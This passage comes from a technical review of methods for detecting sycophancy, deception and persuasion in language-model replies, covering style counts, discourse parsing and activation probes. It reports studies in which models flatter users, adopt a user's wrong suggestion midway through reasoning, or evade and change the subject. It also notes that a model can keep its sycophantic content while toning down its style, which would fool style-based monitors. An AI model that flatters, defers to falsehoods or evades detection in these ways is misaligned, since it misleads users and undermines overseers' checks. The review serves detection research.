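The instruction had a larger effect on the share of adjectives. For GPT-4.1 Mini, d rose from 0.21 in paraphrases to 0.52 in the stronger versions, and for Gemini it rose from 0.38 to 0.82. In its subtler versions, GPT-4.1 Mini used "might" more often than the human authors had (d = 0.45).

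The same four models then judged whether each text was persuasive. Their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 20% lower on subtle rewrites than on the human originals. It was 5% higher on the stronger versions and 10% higher on the new texts. Rates for individual tests can be calculated from the published scores. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 72% of the persuasive news passages that people had written, but only 29% of its own subtle rewrites of them. Gemini's rate fell from 89% to 69% on the same texts, but it also wrongly flagged 46% of the non-persuasive passages, compared with 23% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompt told the models to answer "No" unless they were sure, which probably made them miss more of the subtle cases.

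Classifiers trained on the StyloMetrix features could distinguish GPT-4.1 Mini's paraphrases from human text with 74% to 76% accuracy, and its subtle rewrites with 84% to 87% accuracy. So the rewriting that hid the persuasion from judges made the machine's style easier to spot. Because the texts in both groups were persuasive, the classifiers had learned to recognise who wrote a text rather than to detect hidden persuasion.

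### Seven levels of sycophancy

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, varied the level of sycophancy in replies written by a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. In each prompt, a person introduces themselves and asks a multiple-choice question, often about politics. The model wrote a neutral reply, then revised it three times in succession to make it more sycophantic. It did the same in the opposite direction, towards rejecting the user. The style analysis covers 25 prompts at seven levels, or 175 replies.

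A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored replies from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy). The scores rose with the level, with a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.88, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The table gives averages for five of the levels. Its last three rows show a judge's ratings from 0 to 4.

| | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's sycophancy score | −9.2 | −5.8 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
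| Hedges, % of words | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Politeness words, % of words | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 tokens | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Length in tokens | 351 | 412 | 454 | 431 | 370 |
| Flattery | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Politeness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Agreement with the user's beliefs | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

At the sycophantic end, politeness words and exclamation marks were more common and hedges almost disappeared. Replies were longest at the neutral level. The levels aren't evenly spaced on the judge's scale. Levels −1 and 0 are nearly 12 points apart, while replies from +1 upwards all score close to the maximum. The "neutral" replies are already fairly sycophantic, with an average score of 6.

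The counts are also small. A neutral reply contains about three hedges, and a reply at +1 usually has one or none. The difference is clear across 25 replies, but the count is weak evidence about any single reply.

At +3 the model wrote caricatures, with greetings such as "Most Illustrious, Esteemed, Honourable Representative". Politeness was still high by the word list, but the judge found almost none, presumably because grovelling responses contain polite words without being polite. Agreement with the user's beliefs was highest at +1 and then fell. The scale therefore mostly tracks sycophantic praise and is a poor guide to sycophantic agreement.

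Bohacek and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features inside the model that rose steadily with the level in either direction. A linear classifier that used only these features sorted replies from levels −3, 0 and +3 correctly 98.3% of the time. Judge models scored 54% to 64%, but the comparison was unfair because the neutral replies already had an average sycophancy score of 6, and labelling one sycophantic counted as an error. A judge that made this error on every neutral reply, and made no other errors, would score only 67%.

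A classifier that used all the autoencoder's features also reached 98.3% on the original kind of prompt. On three new sets of prompts, about culture, policy outside the US and office life, it scored between 90.0% and 96.7%, while the classifier that used only the selected features scored between 98.3% and 100%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 60 replies, so the advantage would be one to six replies per set.

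The selected features also mostly tracked praise. Their combined activation had a correlation of 0.75 with the judge's flattery ratings. Its correlations with agreement and with failure to correct the user were both only 0.03, no better than those of randomly chosen features.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers set them to zero while the model wrote. They scored the replies by the share of three ELEPHANT behaviours present: validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing. The best of ten versions of the method averaged 0.33 on 50 prompts, and the worst scored 0.48. The better of two instructions not to be sycophantic also gave 0.33, while steering with more conventional directions gave 0.43 to 0.47. In the example the paper presents as a success, the steered model answers "C" to a question whose only options are A and B, so a reply can score low on sycophancy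 and still dodge the question.

### Calm agreement and warm correction

Style counts measure how a reply is worded, so they can miss sycophantic agreement, which depends on what the reply claims. If the geography professor who thinks Bishkek is in Germany gets the reply "Yes, Bishkek is in Germany," a style count would not flag it, because it contains no praise, intensifier or exclamation mark. The same count would flag "What a great question, professor! Bishkek is actually the capital of Kyrgyzstan!" even though that reply is honest.

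Sycophancy in a neutral tone, which shows the fewest stylistic signs, may also do more harm. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view, and was either complimentary or neutral in tone. Moving towards the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, but made the neutral one seem more authentic and increased trust. Cheng and colleagues also found that endorsement influenced people whether the reply sounded human or machine-like.

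Praise can be hard to count too. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that models mostly overpraise what the user produced, as in "it's a strong, nuanced answer", and seldom the user's intelligence or effort. A general measure of positive wording may miss such praise and can't show whether the answer was strong.

Sycophancy can come with either fewer or more hedges. In Bohacek and colleagues' replies, hedges disappeared as sycophancy increased. In Li and colleagues' study, models told about a user's mood withheld more criticism and used more hedges, with a significant increase in 35 of 49 combinations of model and mood. The two results are compatible because the first study produced gushing praise, while the second mostly found models avoiding a verdict. But a detector that treats few hedges as a sign of sycophancy would work on the first and fail on the second. Li and colleagues therefore measured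 sycophancy by the position a reply takes and analysed its style separately. Counting style features is even less useful for the reasoning that models write before an answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that the length, vocabulary, syntax and sentiment of this reasoning barely change when it turns sycophantic.

### Topic, genre, length and rewriting

A style detector can look more accurate than it is when style varies with topic. *Sycophantic Praise* found unearned praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning, but in only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry. A classifier trained on both sets could score well by recognising moral vocabulary. It would then flag honest replies about ethics and miss the rare flattering reply about chemistry.

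Hicke and Mimno trained models to name the author of 20-to-50-word passages from novels, and kept one novel by each author out of training. Every method did better on new passages from the novels used in training than on passages from the held-out novels, so part of what the models had learned was specific to the book. A flattery detector likewise needs testing on new topics, not just new replies to the same prompts.

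Genre causes similar trouble. When models wrote new persuasive texts for Persuaficial, they used commands much more often than the human originals did (d between 0.60 and 1.25), and Gemma and Gemini added more hashtags. The models seem to have switched to writing campaign posts. A classifier trained on these texts could learn to recognise campaign posts and then miss persuasion in a letter or a medical consultation.

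Dividing by length does not remove every effect of length. "Great question!" usually appears once, at the start, so its rate is ten times higher in a 50-word reply than in a 500-word one. The share of different content words also tends to fall as a text grows, because words repeat. In Persuaficial, the English texts by people average 117 words and the new machine-written texts average 60, so part of the d of 1.41 for GPT-4.1 Mini's new texts probably reflects their length. The stronger rewrites average 118 words, so their effect sizes are easier to trust. Researchers can compare replies of similar length or cut them all to the same number of words.

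A harder problem is that a model can rewrite its responses in a different style and keep the content. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written peer reviews, defines style as the features of a text that can change without altering its core meaning. By that definition, such a rewrite is always possible. If developers train a model to use fewer exclamation marks and compliments, it may agree with users just as much in a flatter tone, and the counts will still show an improvement.

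### Screening, tracking and baselines

Stylometry takes little compute, so it is most useful as a first pass. A developer can count features in millions of replies and send the most effusive or heavily hedged ones to a judge model or a person. This finds only the obvious cases, so the developer also needs to check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many were missed.

Counts can also show that a new version of a model writes differently. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used judge models to compare three generations of Gemini on a sycophancy scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but the generation between them was much more sycophantic. Testing only the oldest and newest would have shown almost no change. Style counts take little compute, so evaluators can run them on every version. They can't show that sycophancy has increased, but a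 sudden drop in hedges or rise in praise is a good reason to investigate and to validate the judge again.

Finally, counts are a baseline for methods that use activations. If a classifier given only length and counts of hedges, exclamation marks and adjectives does as well as a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that it has found anything beyond style. Bohacek and colleagues compared their features with judge models and other activation features, but not with a classifier based on counts. Their replies at −3 and +3 differ so much in flattery and exclamation marks that simple counts might separate most of them. Without that baseline, the 98.3% doesn't show how much the activations add to simple counts.

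## Analysing discourse structure

Counts of words and style features ignore how the parts of a reply fit together. Suppose two people review a business plan whose main weakness is that nobody has bought anything yet:

- Review A: "Although your plan is clear and ambitious, it has no paying customers."
- Review B: "Although your plan has no paying customers, it is clear and ambitious."

The reviews contain the same twelve words and the same praise and criticism, so word counts can't distinguish them. But the owner would think the problem is serious after reading Review A and that it hardly matters after reading Review B. Linguists can describe this difference by analysing discourse, the way clauses and sentences combine into a text.

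### Main points and supporting points

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988, represents a text as a tree. An analyst cuts the text into elementary units, usually clauses, and joins neighbouring units into larger spans until one covers the whole text. The analyst labels each join with the relation between its two spans, such as cause, contrast, concession or elaboration. One span is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the other is the satellite, which supports it, although some joins have two nuclei of equal rank.

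Each review has two units joined by a concession relation. The clause that begins with "although" is the satellite. In Review A the satellite is the praise and the nucleus is the criticism, and Review B has the reverse. Deleting the satellites leaves a rough summary of each review, "it has no paying customers" for A and "it is clear and ambitious" for B.

But the two trees have the same shape and labels. To tell the reviews apart, a program also has to identify which unit is praise and which is criticism. To classify Review B as flattering, it would need outside knowledge about business plans, namely that a lack of customers matters more than clarity.

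### What parsers produce and where they go wrong

A parser is a program that builds the tree. DMRST, the parser used in *Language Model Sentence Completion with a Parser-Driven Rhetorical Control Method* (2024), outputs a tree in which every link joins two parts and has one of 42 labels. Each label combines one of 18 relations with a ranking.

Many parsers work through a text from left to right, choosing between two actions. "Shift" puts the next unit on a stack, and "reduce" joins the top two spans on the stack and labels the join. If Review A continued "so I would wait", a parser might shift the first two units, reduce them with the label "concession", shift the third unit and reduce again with the label "cause". The parser normally can't undo a join, so an early mistake leaves the wrong spans on the stack for later steps.

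The labels are hard to assign because the wording often doesn't determine them. In *RAG-RST*, Sediqin and Argamon (2026) note that the same two clauses can be elaboration or background depending on the writer's purpose, and that annotators rely on agreed conventions to choose. Given only a pair of units, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.79 for the ranking and 0.74 for the relation. When the researchers also gave the model the labels of similar pairs, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.79.

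Their complete parser outperformed nine earlier systems on 38 newspaper articles. It scored 0.89 for finding the right spans, 0.79 for spans with the right ranking, 0.71 for spans with the right relation and 0.67 for spans with both. A label counts only if its span is right, so dividing these scores by 0.89 gives the labels' accuracy on correctly found spans. The ranking is right in about 89% of those spans, and both labels are right in about three quarters. Ranking errors are especially harmful here because swapping nucleus and satellite turns the message of Review A into that of Review B.

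Accuracy may also drop on other kinds of text. *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (2025) reports that parsers overfit to the language, subject matter and style of their training data. In *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing*, Maekawa, Hirao and colleagues (2024) built parsers from large language models. These parsers found spans about as well on an unfamiliar collection, so overfitting may be a smaller problem for them. But a chatbot's advice differs from a news article in many ways, so a parser needs separate validation on chatbot advice.

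### The questions a passage answers

Another approach represents each passage by the question it answers, which linguists call the question under discussion. A paragraph about sales might answer "Who will buy this?" Writers seldom state these questions, so an analyst or a model has to infer them.

Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDsim*, used such questions to measure how similar two texts are in structure. GPT-4o divides each text into segments, removes names and other details, and writes one or two abstract questions for each segment. It then looks for the sentences in the other text that answer each question. The similarity of segment i in the first text to segment j in the second is

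sim(i → j) = average over the questions q from segment i of (answers to q in segment j / all answers to q in the second text)

Suppose segment i produces two questions. In the second text, four sentences answer the first question, and three of them are in segment j. Two sentences answer the second question, and one of them is in segment j. The similarity is (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625. The program repeats the calculation in the other direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores a and b, 2ab / (a + b). If the reverse score is 0.4, the result is 0.49.

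People find this task difficult too. When pairs of linguistics students marked the sentences that answered a question, both students had marked only 45% of the sentences that either had. QUDsim's matches between segments had an F1 score of 0.38 against the students' matches, only slightly higher than the 0.36 from simply asking GPT-4o mini to rate structural similarity. Word overlap scored 0.30.

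QUDsim would probably treat the two reviews as equivalent, since both answer "What are the plan's strengths and weaknesses?" Questions may be more useful for detecting omissions. The hypothetical fitness assistant that withholds the risks of excessive exercise does not answer "What could go wrong?", and checking its response against a list of questions that good advice should answer would reveal the omission.

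### Structure as a sign of authorship

Researchers have mostly used these methods to compare the writing of models and people. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, counted RST relations in human and model texts. People used relatively more temporal relations and more attribution, which credits a statement to a source, while models used more elaboration and cause. The researchers describe the models' structures as flatter, but they base this on the mix of relations rather than on measured tree depth.

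They also found that the mix of relations mostly stays the same when a text is edited. They listed how often each relation occurred in a text and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. Human texts had an average similarity of 0.92 to versions that a model had polished, but 0.84 to texts that a model had written. Model texts had a similarity of 0.95 to versions edited to seem human. The scores varied enough between texts that their ranges overlapped.

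This stability could be an advantage over word counts, which change when a model adopts a flatter tone. But a list of relations doesn't show which part is the nucleus and which is the satellite. Reviews A and B each contain one concession, so their similarity would be 1.

QUDsim also detects habits of model writing. Namuduri and colleagues compared 90 texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 10 by people. Obituaries of different people had more structure in common when models wrote them than when humans did. Pairs of texts from different models shared between 0.8 and 1.2 runs of two matching segments on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 when a person wrote one of the texts. The human texts averaged 1,216 words and the models' texts 455, which may explain part of the gap.

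These differences help identify machine-written text, but they can't identify flattery or manipulation, because a model's honest replies may have the same machine-like structure as its flattering ones.

### Reasoning under a user's suggestion

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, from March 2026, looks for sycophantic agreement in the reasoning that models write before they answer. The researchers gave six models more than 6,100 multiple-choice questions. About half had a correct answer, and the rest, such as moral dilemmas, did not. Each question came in a neutral version, one in which the user suggested an answer, and one in which "a Stanford professor" did. The suggested answer was never correct and never the one the model had given to the neutral version, so a model that adopted it counted as sycophantic.

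Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly, it switched to the professor's suggestion 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its rate rising from 16% to 25%. A lower rate didn't always mean that a model had kept its original answer. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave neither its original answer nor the professor's in about a third of cases, compared with 4% to 5% without reasoning.

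The researchers then analysed the reasoning text of three open models. They compared texts written with and without a suggestion, using Cohen's d and Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ without assuming that both groups vary equally. On every measure of length, vocabulary, syntax and sentiment, d was between −0.18 and 0.09. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but even tiny differences can reach significance in a sample of thousands of texts.

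Measures of coherence changed more. The entity graph links sentences that share a noun, and lexical chains are series of related words running through a text. Lexical cohesion and repetition measure how much of the wording connects to earlier words. A positive d means the measure fell when the prompt contained a suggestion.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity graph | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
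| Lexical chains | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Lexical cohesion | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| Repetition | 0.23 | −0.63 | −0.02 |

Llama's reasoning became more repetitive, Qwen's became less so and Gemma's barely changed. No measure moved clearly in the same direction in all three models, so a detector that relied on a single measure would probably fail on another model. Even the largest effect, −0.63, corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.67 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The measures track shared words and topics, not concessions or main points, so the study does not test RST.

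The comparison probably understates how much sycophantic reasoning differs from neutral reasoning, because it groups texts by their prompt and not by their final answer. Many texts written under a suggestion did not end on the suggested answer, and the study's counts imply that only about 26% of Qwen's classified replies did. If only those replies differed from neutral reasoning, the average difference would be about a quarter of the difference in those replies.

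The researchers also tracked which answer each model favoured as it reasoned. They cut each text into ten parts, stopped after each part and prompted for the answer. A Tuned Lens, a small trained component that translates a layer's activations into predictions of the next token, gave scores called logits for the two answers of interest. The measure is their difference:

ΔL = logit(neutral answer) − logit(suggested answer)

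If ΔL is 1, the neutral answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the suggested one. If ΔL is negative, the suggested answer is more probable.

In texts that ended in sycophancy, the model's preference shifted towards the suggestion during the reasoning, even on questions where the model had resisted when it answered directly. In texts where reasoning corrected a sycophantic direct answer, the preference shifted the other way. The researchers conclude that the prompt does not determine the outcome in advance. However, they sorted the texts by final answer, so each group's curve had to end on the side of that answer. The curves are informative in where they start and how gradually they move. Finding the sentence that changes the outcome requires sampling new continuations from different points in the text.

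The text seldom revealed these shifts. When reasoning corrected the model, the text usually neither mentioned the suggestion nor gave it extra attention. When reasoning ended in sycophancy, a judge model looked for the flaw in the argument. On questions with a correct answer, the most common flaw was an abrupt switch to the suggestion after reasoning that supported another answer or none. On the other questions, it was one-sided reasoning that listed only the points in favour of the suggested option.

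In one example, a teacher who has always criticised a genre of music accidentally reveals that they like a song from it, and the user thinks the teacher should not admit this. Qwen's reasoning lists benefits of admitting it and even suggests how, but concludes that the teacher shouldn't. Each sentence is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the rest. A structural method should catch this kind of fault. But the judge labelled only sycophantic texts, so the study doesn't show how often neutral reasoning is just as one-sided or inconsistent.

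### Rhetoric, hedging and evidence

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026), the main discourse-level work on hedging, compares 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four recent models. It separates "genuine" markers, which tie a claim to evidence or a degree of confidence, from "performed" hesitancy, which only sounds uncertain. A program that counts hedge words misses this distinction because it treats "some studies suggest" and "this is a complex question" alike. A language model labelled both kinds of marker, along with rhetorical devices and the way each essay ended.

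Bakhshi combines the counts, each divided by the number of sentences, in a score for the mismatch between rhetoric and evidence:

mismatch = (rhetorical devices × performed markers) / (genuine markers + 1)

An essay with 0.2 devices, 0.1 performed markers and 0.25 genuine markers per sentence scores 0.02 / 1.25 = 0.016.

| Feature | Experts | Other people | Models | Significant difference between groups |
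|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 | Yes |
| Groups of three parallel phrases per essay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Essays that end on an open question | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | Yes |
| Essays that end with a tidy resolution | 66.7% | 69.3% | 76.0% | No |

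The two human groups did not differ significantly in mismatch or performed hesitancy. Models also spread their rhetorical devices more evenly through an essay than people did. Two other features, ending too early and speculating at length, showed no significant differences. The study found no difference among the four models on the combined scores, but it could easily have missed one because it had only 12 to 31 essays from each model.

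The mismatch score depends very little on genuine markers. Doubling them in the example, from 0.25 to 0.5 per sentence, lowers the score only from 0.016 to 0.013, whereas doubling the performed markers doubles it. The score is therefore close to the product of rhetoric and performed hesitancy. "Some studies suggest" counts as genuine whether or not the studies exist, and the score includes no measure of the model's confidence.

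The prompts also complicate the comparison, because they told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", whereas the human writers had no such instructions. Bakhshi suspects that these instructions reduced performed hesitancy in the models' essays, but they could equally have increased both the hesitancy and the open endings. Bakhshi also did not systematically check the annotating model's labels against human coders. The study is better evidence that models hedge in a distinctive style than that they hedge too much.

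### Tests on persuasion and sycophancy

No published study appears to have tested whether RST trees or questions under discussion can distinguish flattering or manipulative model replies from ordinary ones. The closest work on manipulation concerns persuasion by human writers. Li and Xiao (2021) built a parser for persuasive online comments in *Neural-based RST Parsing And Analysis In Persuasive Discourse*. *Discourse Structures Guided Fine-grained Propaganda Identification* (2023) uses relations between neighbouring sentences to help detect propaganda in news.

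Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim (2025), in *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts*, used language models to label the discourse relation in each of a set of passages where people had already marked persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or casting doubt. The models did this poorly individually, with average F1 scores from 0.23 to 0.35, so the researchers had nine classifiers vote. F1 was 0.45 when at least five agreed and 0.74 when all nine did, but all nine agreed on only 204 of 2,064 passages.

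Particular techniques were associated with six of the 22 relations: cause, purpose, contrast, concession, condition and evidence meant to induce belief. In one passage that casts doubt, the writer first sounds fair by conceding that we may never know exactly what happened in a shooter's hotel room, then says that new information calls the official story into question.

Turk and colleagues did not test their suggestion that using these six relations would make writing more persuasive. They compared persuasion techniques with one another, not with unpersuasive text, and did not measure whether readers changed their minds. They also kept only passages of one or two sentences, so their results don't cover the structure of a whole reply.

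The nearest test for sycophancy is *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoken conversations that included 616 people, most of whom discussed feminism with GPT-4o. The model had instructions to maintain either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, or to take no side. A judge model then coded the rhetorical moves in 452 conversations.

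GPT-4o was more evasive when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It hedged in 89% of those conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two groups, and changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%. It addressed the user's reasons in 92% of conversations with people who shared its assigned view, but in only 25% with people who disagreed. In question-under-discussion terms, it often answered a different question from the one the user raised. Coding these moves requires the whole exchange, because a change of subject can be recognised only from the earlier turns.

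The judge also labelled 87% to 98% of conversations in each group sycophantic. Sycophancy made people feel that the model agreed with them and was persuasive, but Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and how much people's opinions changed. The estimate of this association is imprecise because so few conversations were free of sycophancy. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.4 points on the 11-point opinion scale, which includes effects as large as the 0.38-point shift that GPT-4o produced by arguing that feminism had gone too far.

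## Reading a trait from activations and combining evidence across tokens

Unlike word counts and discourse analysis, which use only the text, probes use the model's activations. These can hold information that the words of a reply lack, such as whether the user's claim was true. Probes also add little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes used about a millionth as much computation as medium-sized language models that did the same job about equally well.

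A simple probe scores one activation vector at a time, and a reply of 200 tokens has 200 vectors at every layer. To get one score for the reply, researchers must decide which tokens to use and how to combine them. The best choice depends on whether the trait changes the whole reply a little or a few words a lot.

### From pairs of examples to a direction

Researchers usually start with contrastive pairs, in which one example shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. Bajwa and Poesio, who compared ways of building probes in October 2026, made pairs for deception from 306 true facts. They removed the last five words of each fact and put the rest after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The words of the fact are the same in both versions, so any difference in their activations comes from the instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*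 (2026) that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed.

The next step is to choose which tokens the probe uses. One of the instructions contains the word "deceptive", so a probe that used its tokens could succeed by detecting that word. Bajwa and Poesio therefore used only the tokens of the unfinished fact. For sycophancy, they used only the model's reply. Their third behaviour was awareness of high stakes, meaning situations where a model's output could have serious consequences. For this behaviour, they used every word of the user's message but removed the formatting tokens, which were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the total.

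They then chose a layer by measuring how well a simple probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B ranked training examples left out of the fitting. They chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

Finally, they fitted a direction w using both the difference of means, as in the simple probe described earlier, and logistic regression. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels, so it also accounts for how much activations vary within each class. Suppose that two of the numbers in an activation vector both rise by 1, on average, when the behaviour is present. Within each class, the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second 0.5. The difference of means weights them equally, and the resulting scores separate the classes by 0.66 standard deviations. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the best weighting gives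 the second 36 times the weight of the first and separates the classes by 2.03 standard deviations. Logistic regression can approach those weights with enough data, but it can also fit accidental patterns in the training examples.

### Five pooling rules

Each token t gets a score sₜ = w · hₜ, where w is the direction and hₜ is the token's activation vector. A pooling rule combines the scores of all n tokens into one score.

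| Rule | Score for the reply |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / k over all runs of k neighbouring tokens |
| Attention | a₁(v · h₁) + … + aₙ(v · hₙ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / [exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hₙ)] |

Attention pooling learns two directions from the training data. The direction q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines what the token adds to the score. The weights aₜ sum to 1. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a softmax rule, which computes the weights from the token scores and can be set to behave more like the mean or the maximum. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 pooling methods, including averages over only the tokens in names of people and places.

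The rule affects a reply's combined score even when the trait is absent. If the scores of a 200-token reply are then independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. Their maximum is typically about 2.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

| | Mean of the scores | Maximum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| No trait | 0 | about 2.75 |
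| Trait adds 0.3 to every token | 0.3 | about 3.05 |
| Trait makes one token score 5 | 0.025 | 5 |

A trait that adds 0.3 to every token raises the mean by about 4 of its standard deviations (0.3 / 0.07), which gives an AUROC of more than 0.99. The maximum rises by less than one standard deviation, and its AUROC is only about 0.7. When one token scores 5, the mean rises by about a third of a standard deviation, which is very hard to detect. The same reply is easy to detect from the maximum, because noise alone would produce a score above 5 in only about one reply in 17,000.

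Rolling means suit a trait that fills a sentence or two. If 20 neighbouring tokens each gain 1 point, the mean of the whole reply rises by only 1.4 standard deviations. But the mean of those 20 tokens is about 1, and noise alone would push a 20-token mean above 0.8 anywhere in the reply in at most 3% of replies.

Real token scores aren't independent, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If 200 correlated scores carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the 0.3 shift amounts to 1.3 standard deviations instead of 4. The last token's score would contain just one sample of the noise, but its activation may already summarise the reply.

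### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio paired each of the two ways of fitting a direction with last-token and mean pooling, and added an attention probe trained with logistic regression. They tested all five probes on held-out examples similar to the training data and on a second set of different data. For deception, this second set was the 54 examples with identical answers described earlier and 742 role-playing examples in which a character has a reason to lie. For high stakes it was 2,984 real conversations, and for sycophancy it was 1,000 exchanges about arithmetic. The table gives AUROCs.

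| Test data | Difference of means, last token | Difference of means, mean | Logistic regression, last token | Logistic regression, mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same kind | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deception, identical answers | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, role-playing | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes, same kind | 0.885 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
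| High stakes, real conversations | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, same kind | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

On real conversations, the three probes that used every token detected high stakes better than the two that used only the last token (0.774 for the best, compared with 0.687). McKenzie and colleagues had found the same with Llama-3.3-70B, where attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best and using only the last token worked poorly. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on many details, so the evidence is spread across many tokens.

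The last token was best for sycophancy because the training data use Vennemeyer and colleagues' one-line templates, which put the answer near the end. Averaging mixes that answer with many tokens that are nearly the same in both classes. The attention probe learned to avoid this, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer. These replies therefore resemble the case of a single high-scoring token, so a high AUROC on them is not evidence that the probe can detect sycophancy spread through a long reply.

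The estimators also differed in how well they transferred. With last-token pooling, logistic regression fell from 0.996 to 0.818 when the deception test changed to use identical answers, while the difference of means stayed at about 0.95. But with mean pooling, logistic regression was the best detector on both the role-playing examples and the real conversations.

McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe scored about 0.96 on the same real conversations, compared with 0.755 here. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model explains the gap. But they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' scores for one kind of probe at three model sizes: 0.887 with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 with 27 billion and 0.916 with 70 billion. If size has a similar effect here, it accounts for only a small part of the 0.2 gap, and differences in training data and token choice may matter more.

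AUROC can also make a probe look more useful than it is in practice. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe with an AUROC of 0.774 caught only 5% of the high-stakes ones. The best sycophancy probe caught 86% of sycophantic replies of the familiar kind at that threshold, but 20% of those about arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

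### Agreement, false claims and false answers

A sycophancy probe might score well by detecting something simpler, such as agreement with the user. Bajwa and Poesio did not check their probes for this, but they argue that a perfect score would require a probe to take into account both whether the model agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is true.

But a probe could also get a perfect score by detecting false answers, without using any information about the user, because every sycophantic reply in their data is false and every candid reply is true.

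*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes data that rule out the agreement shortcut. The model gives the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", in both members of a pair, and only the truth of the user's claim changes. But a probe could still succeed by detecting that the user said something false. The AUROC that each shortcut would achieve follows from how the researchers built the data.

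| What the probe detects | Bajwa and Poesio's training data | *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| A false claim by the user | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| A false answer by the model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To rule out the last shortcut, researchers need examples in which the user is right and the model wrongly disagrees, because such replies are false but not sycophantic. Testing a probe on all four combinations of right or wrong user claims and right or wrong model answers would show whether it detects deference or only one component of it, such as falsehood.

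### Adding the directions back

Bajwa and Poesio also tested whether their directions affect the model by adding a direction to the activations at five neighbouring layers. They scaled it so that a strength of +1 moved the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. They steered with the mean-pooled directions and the attention probe's direction, but not with the last-token directions, which included their best sycophancy detector.

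They measured the effect in two ways. For what they call the model's self-report, they steered the model as it read a transcript without the behaviour, then asked whether the behaviour was present. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

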